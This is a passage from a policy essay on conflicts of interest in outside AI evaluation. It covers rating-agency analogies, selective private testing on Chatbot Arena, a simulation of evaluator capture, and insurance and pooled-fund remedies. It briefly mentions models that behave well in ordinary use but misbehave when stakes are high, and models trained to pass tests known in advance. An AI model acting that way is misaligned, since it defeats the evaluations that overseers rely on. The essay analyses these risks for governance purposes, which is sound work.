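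Shopping also requires several opinions on the same question, and AI developers have few to choose from. Most evaluators specialise in one kind of risk or method. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff on the safety of the most advanced models. A developer that disliked Apollo's report on deception would struggle to find an equally respected substitute. This protection could end if new laws create demand for evaluations faster than evaluators can train staff.

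A developer can also obtain a favourable report, without the auditor reporting anything false, by narrowing the question. Raji and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sold automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently test HireVue's data or models. HireVue controlled the publicity and made readers sign a confidentiality agreement.

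How soon people discover an evaluator's error depends on what it tested. Customers will notice within days of a model's release if the evaluator overstated its programming skill, but a mistaken conclusion that the model would never act against its overseers may stay hidden until there is an accident. Outsiders could compare rating agencies' grades with decades of corporate defaults. There is no such record of severe AI accidents, which makes both bias and honest error harder to detect.

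The comparison is weakest because developers need a good evaluation less than bond issuers needed a high rating. A pension fund often couldn't buy a bond without a high rating, but a developer can usually sell access to a model that no outsider has evaluated. A developer that expects a bad report therefore has more reason to avoid the evaluation than to seek an inflated one.

Law is starting to attach legal benefits to outside evaluation. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign must obtain outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. In return, regulators presume that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, notes that certification under Connecticut's pilot would help a company in court, and that a version of California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers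 from some lawsuits. Opp and colleagues' model of capital rules suggests that developers could pay for a certificate nobody believes if it brings a large enough legal benefit.

Evaluators of the most advanced models also have only a few possible clients, even fewer than the rating agencies had for subprime mortgage deals. An evaluator that depended on fees could lose much of its income by offending one client.

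### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The closest evidence from AI comes from a popular leaderboard, not a safety audit. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, users type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of the votes between them.

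Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Arena let some developers test many unreleased variants in private and publish a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, while academic labs tested none.

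This is the best-of-N problem from the rating models, with users' votes in place of agencies' opinions. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they could only simulate how much Meta might have gained. Their paper gives inconsistent estimates of about 50 points from testing 20 variants and about 100 points from testing only 10. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10 is 1.54 above, so the first estimate implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65.

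They also ran a small experiment on Arena, submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the simulated gains depend on how widely the researchers chose to spread the variants' scores. It calculated that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes arrived. If old and new votes count equally, another 3,000 votes would halve the advantage to about 5.5 points. Rating agencies had no comparable stream of new evidence to correct an overly generous AAA rating.

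Arena also objected that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than normal statistical error. But a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that error. The margins of error in the experiment were about 21 points either way. If these were 95 percent intervals, choosing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 would add about 21. A model with a 21-point lead wins only 53 percent of votes, but that lead can move it up several places on a leaderboard where scores are close.

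Arena's strongest argument is that private testing helps developers find the variant that users prefer. The higher score is then mostly genuine, provided the public gets the same model. Meta, however, entered a special version of Llama 4. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Even a genuine gain on the leaderboard may not improve a model's performance elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Training a model to do well on Arena would still resemble what bankers did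 when they designed CDOs to fit a rating model.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in tighter rules for its larger rivals. Arena denied favouring those rivals and said it let any developer test as many variants as its system could handle. It had helped Cohere test nine in early 2025.

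LMArena's September 2025 policy adopted neither proposal. Developers could still test several variants, and only they saw the private results. The policy marked a tested model's score as preliminary until enough people had voted after the model's release. By April 2026, Arena also required developers that launched a model early on its site to confirm in writing that the public would get the same model. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but developers can still keep the results of rejected variants private.

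Arena had no paid product when Meta ran its tests, so selective publication became common there without any fee. It began selling evaluations to developers and other companies in September 2025. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), these sales reached an annual rate of $100 million within eight months. Arena's announcement of its January fundraising names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with, and Arena ranks the models of all three. Sacra, a market research firm, infers from the rapid growth that a few large customers supplied most of the early revenue.

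Arena is therefore more like a rating agency than it was when Singh and colleagues studied it, though this doesn't show that it favours its customers. Users cast the votes, so Arena can't simply award a client a better score, but it decides how often each model appears and when to retire it. In early 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, compared with 3.3 percent for the startup Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Developers receive data from these contests, so more appearances can help them improve their models.

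### A simulation of an evaluator that charges fees

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer simulation in which six developers compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, produce public scores for each developer's model. Customers choose partly by these scores, but their satisfaction depends on what the models can do. The simulation tracks the gap between the scores and the models' actual capabilities.

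In one version, the evaluator becomes a business that lets developers pay to make up to ten submissions a month and publishes each developer's best result. Paying developers also get early information about how new benchmarks weigh different abilities. This information moves their estimates 70 percent of the way to the true weights. A parent company gives some developers extra money for submissions. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, is roughly comparable to the early information, since a sponsor may learn about a test before its competitors do.

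The researchers ran this version twice with AI models making the strategic decisions, and compared each run with a matching one in which the evaluator wasn't a business. The gap between scores and satisfaction was wider when the evaluator was a business, by 0.011 in one comparison and 0.008 in the other. These differences are small, since scores are typically around 0.7 and changing only the random starting conditions in other runs moved a similar measure of the gap by as much as 0.08.

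In the runs with AI decision-makers, one developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share while putting slightly less of its budget into safety. Market concentration fell in these runs and rose in 30 others that used fixed rules instead, but neither change was statistically reliable.

The simulation's design also makes some widening likely, because developers keep their best scores and pay fees that get them more attempts. Dave and colleagues set the value of early information high enough for its effect to stand out from random variation. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it can't show how real evaluators behave.

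In the version of the simulation called "evaluator capture", the evaluator sells extra attempts and information but never lowers its standards. It also faces no rival and has no reputation to lose. This version is therefore closer to rating shopping than to an agency relaxing its criteria to keep a client.

### Shopping and catering in the AI debate

Writers who apply the rating analogy to AI mostly focus on rating shopping. Kalkar and colleagues write that a bank that failed to get AAA from one agency went to another. Weil also describes issuers shopping for an agency that would approve their securities, but he adds that competition pressured the agencies to be lenient.

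This account leaves out the evidence of catering in CDOs, where the stricter agency tended to follow the more lenient one, and the damage done by mistaken rating models. An AI evaluator with no conflict of interest but poor tests could likewise give a dangerous model a good report.

One popular remedy is a rule requiring developers to publish every evaluation they commission. As with ratings, such a rule would expose shopping but not lenient standards. A developer could also ask several evaluators about their methods and hire only the one with the easiest test, which would leave no rejected report to publish.

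Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts. An evaluator has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one success in 20 attempts, but only a 23 percent chance in 5 attempts. If evaluators compete for invitations by making their tests shorter and cheaper, they may all settle on 5 attempts. Every report could then be public and accurate even though most evaluators never saw the model succeed at the task.

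Minimum testing standards would help, as would having a second team repeat part of the work, as in the Gujarat trial. Repeating a test of an AI model is much easier than checking a credit rating, because the second team can run the same saved version of the model within days. But detailed standards can quickly become outdated, and developers may train their models to pass any test they know in advance.

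### Mandatory insurance

Weil wants the law to require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's safety, perhaps with the help of a specialist evaluator, and pay for harm the developer caused. It would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the client if it overestimated it. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay, which takes less AI expertise than judging evaluators' work.

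Weil's main precedents come from American product safety. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they paid when faulty electrical equipment burned down buildings. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars. Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories for its tests, an arrangement much like issuer-pays. Weil thinks this works because buyers are usually the people a fault would hurt, so they insist on honest testing.

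AI can harm people who never chose to use it, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Buyers of bonds with inflated AAA ratings had their own or their clients' money at stake, whereas a company that uses an AI model has less reason to care about a risk that falls mainly on strangers, so it will put less pressure on evaluators to be accurate.

Insurers would find it difficult to price a risk without a record of past losses. Weil replies that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had such records, and that they can charge more where evidence is limited. Developers could then reduce their premiums by making their systems easier to examine. Policies would usually last a year, with a new assessment after a major change such as a much larger training run.

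Insurance works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million, so the premium reflects 1 percent of the risk. Weil accepts that insurance can't cover such disasters by itself. He would add government oversight, make insurers liable for false risk assessments, and consider requiring all the leading developers to share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes.

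He also argues that precautions against insurable accidents, such as better containment and security, reduce the risk of catastrophes too. This is plausible for many accidents, but less so for those caused by a model that behaves well in ordinary use and misbehaves only when the stakes are very high.

Bearing the risk doesn't guarantee a good assessment, as Weil acknowledges. Before the 2008 crisis, many banks and investors had their own money in mortgage securities and still misjudged them badly. An insurer can also collect premiums for years before a rare loss occurs, which makes a careless insurer look more successful than a careful one.

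### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator. A law would require developers to pay into a common fund, with larger fees for more complicated assessments. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign the work and pay for it. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in how the administrator was run.

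Evaluators would bid by submitting a detailed test plan. The administrator would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing costs. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a further competition. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement. The evaluator would earn its fee by completing the agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable report or for finding more faults.

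Other industries already use parts of this arrangement. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but they don't choose the reviewer. Listed companies must also fund the board that oversees their auditors. In 2022, Raji and colleagues recommended that AI auditing use a central fund or let a regulator choose the auditor. Their evidence included the Gujarat trial.

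The fund would also keep a protected reserve to pay for repeat evaluations, and neither developers nor the original evaluator could block them. This may be its most valuable feature, since repeat measurements were part of the package of reforms that worked in Gujarat.

Weil's objection to licensed evaluators also applies to the fund. The body that approves evaluators and reviews their work needs enough expertise to question technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If a government could easily create such a body, it would have less need for private evaluators. Companies can also influence a system in which they no longer choose the assessor. Insurers, for example, sought and obtained easier capital rules for mortgage securities under such a system.

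The administrator would also pay an evaluator for following its approved plan, so a weak plan could produce a weak evaluation that met every rule. Kalkar and colleagues would let past quality reviews affect who gets future work, which should discourage weak plans if the reviewers can recognise them.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several sources of payment other than the developer: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy, business customers in high-risk sectors, or some combination. They see particular promise in payment by insurers or regulators but don't recommend a model, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. Weil is a co-author, so their interest in insurance isn't independent support for his proposal.

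Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and overheads (an invented figure), a levy of $120 million a year would support 300 evaluators. By the middle of 2026, Arena alone was selling evaluations at a rate close to $120 million a year. But if an industry body collected the levy and chose the evaluators, developers would still collectively control the choice.

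If business customers paid for evaluations, the arrangement would resemble investor-pays and share its free-rider problem. A hospital that did pay would mainly want to know about risks to its patients and its own liability, and might not care whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.
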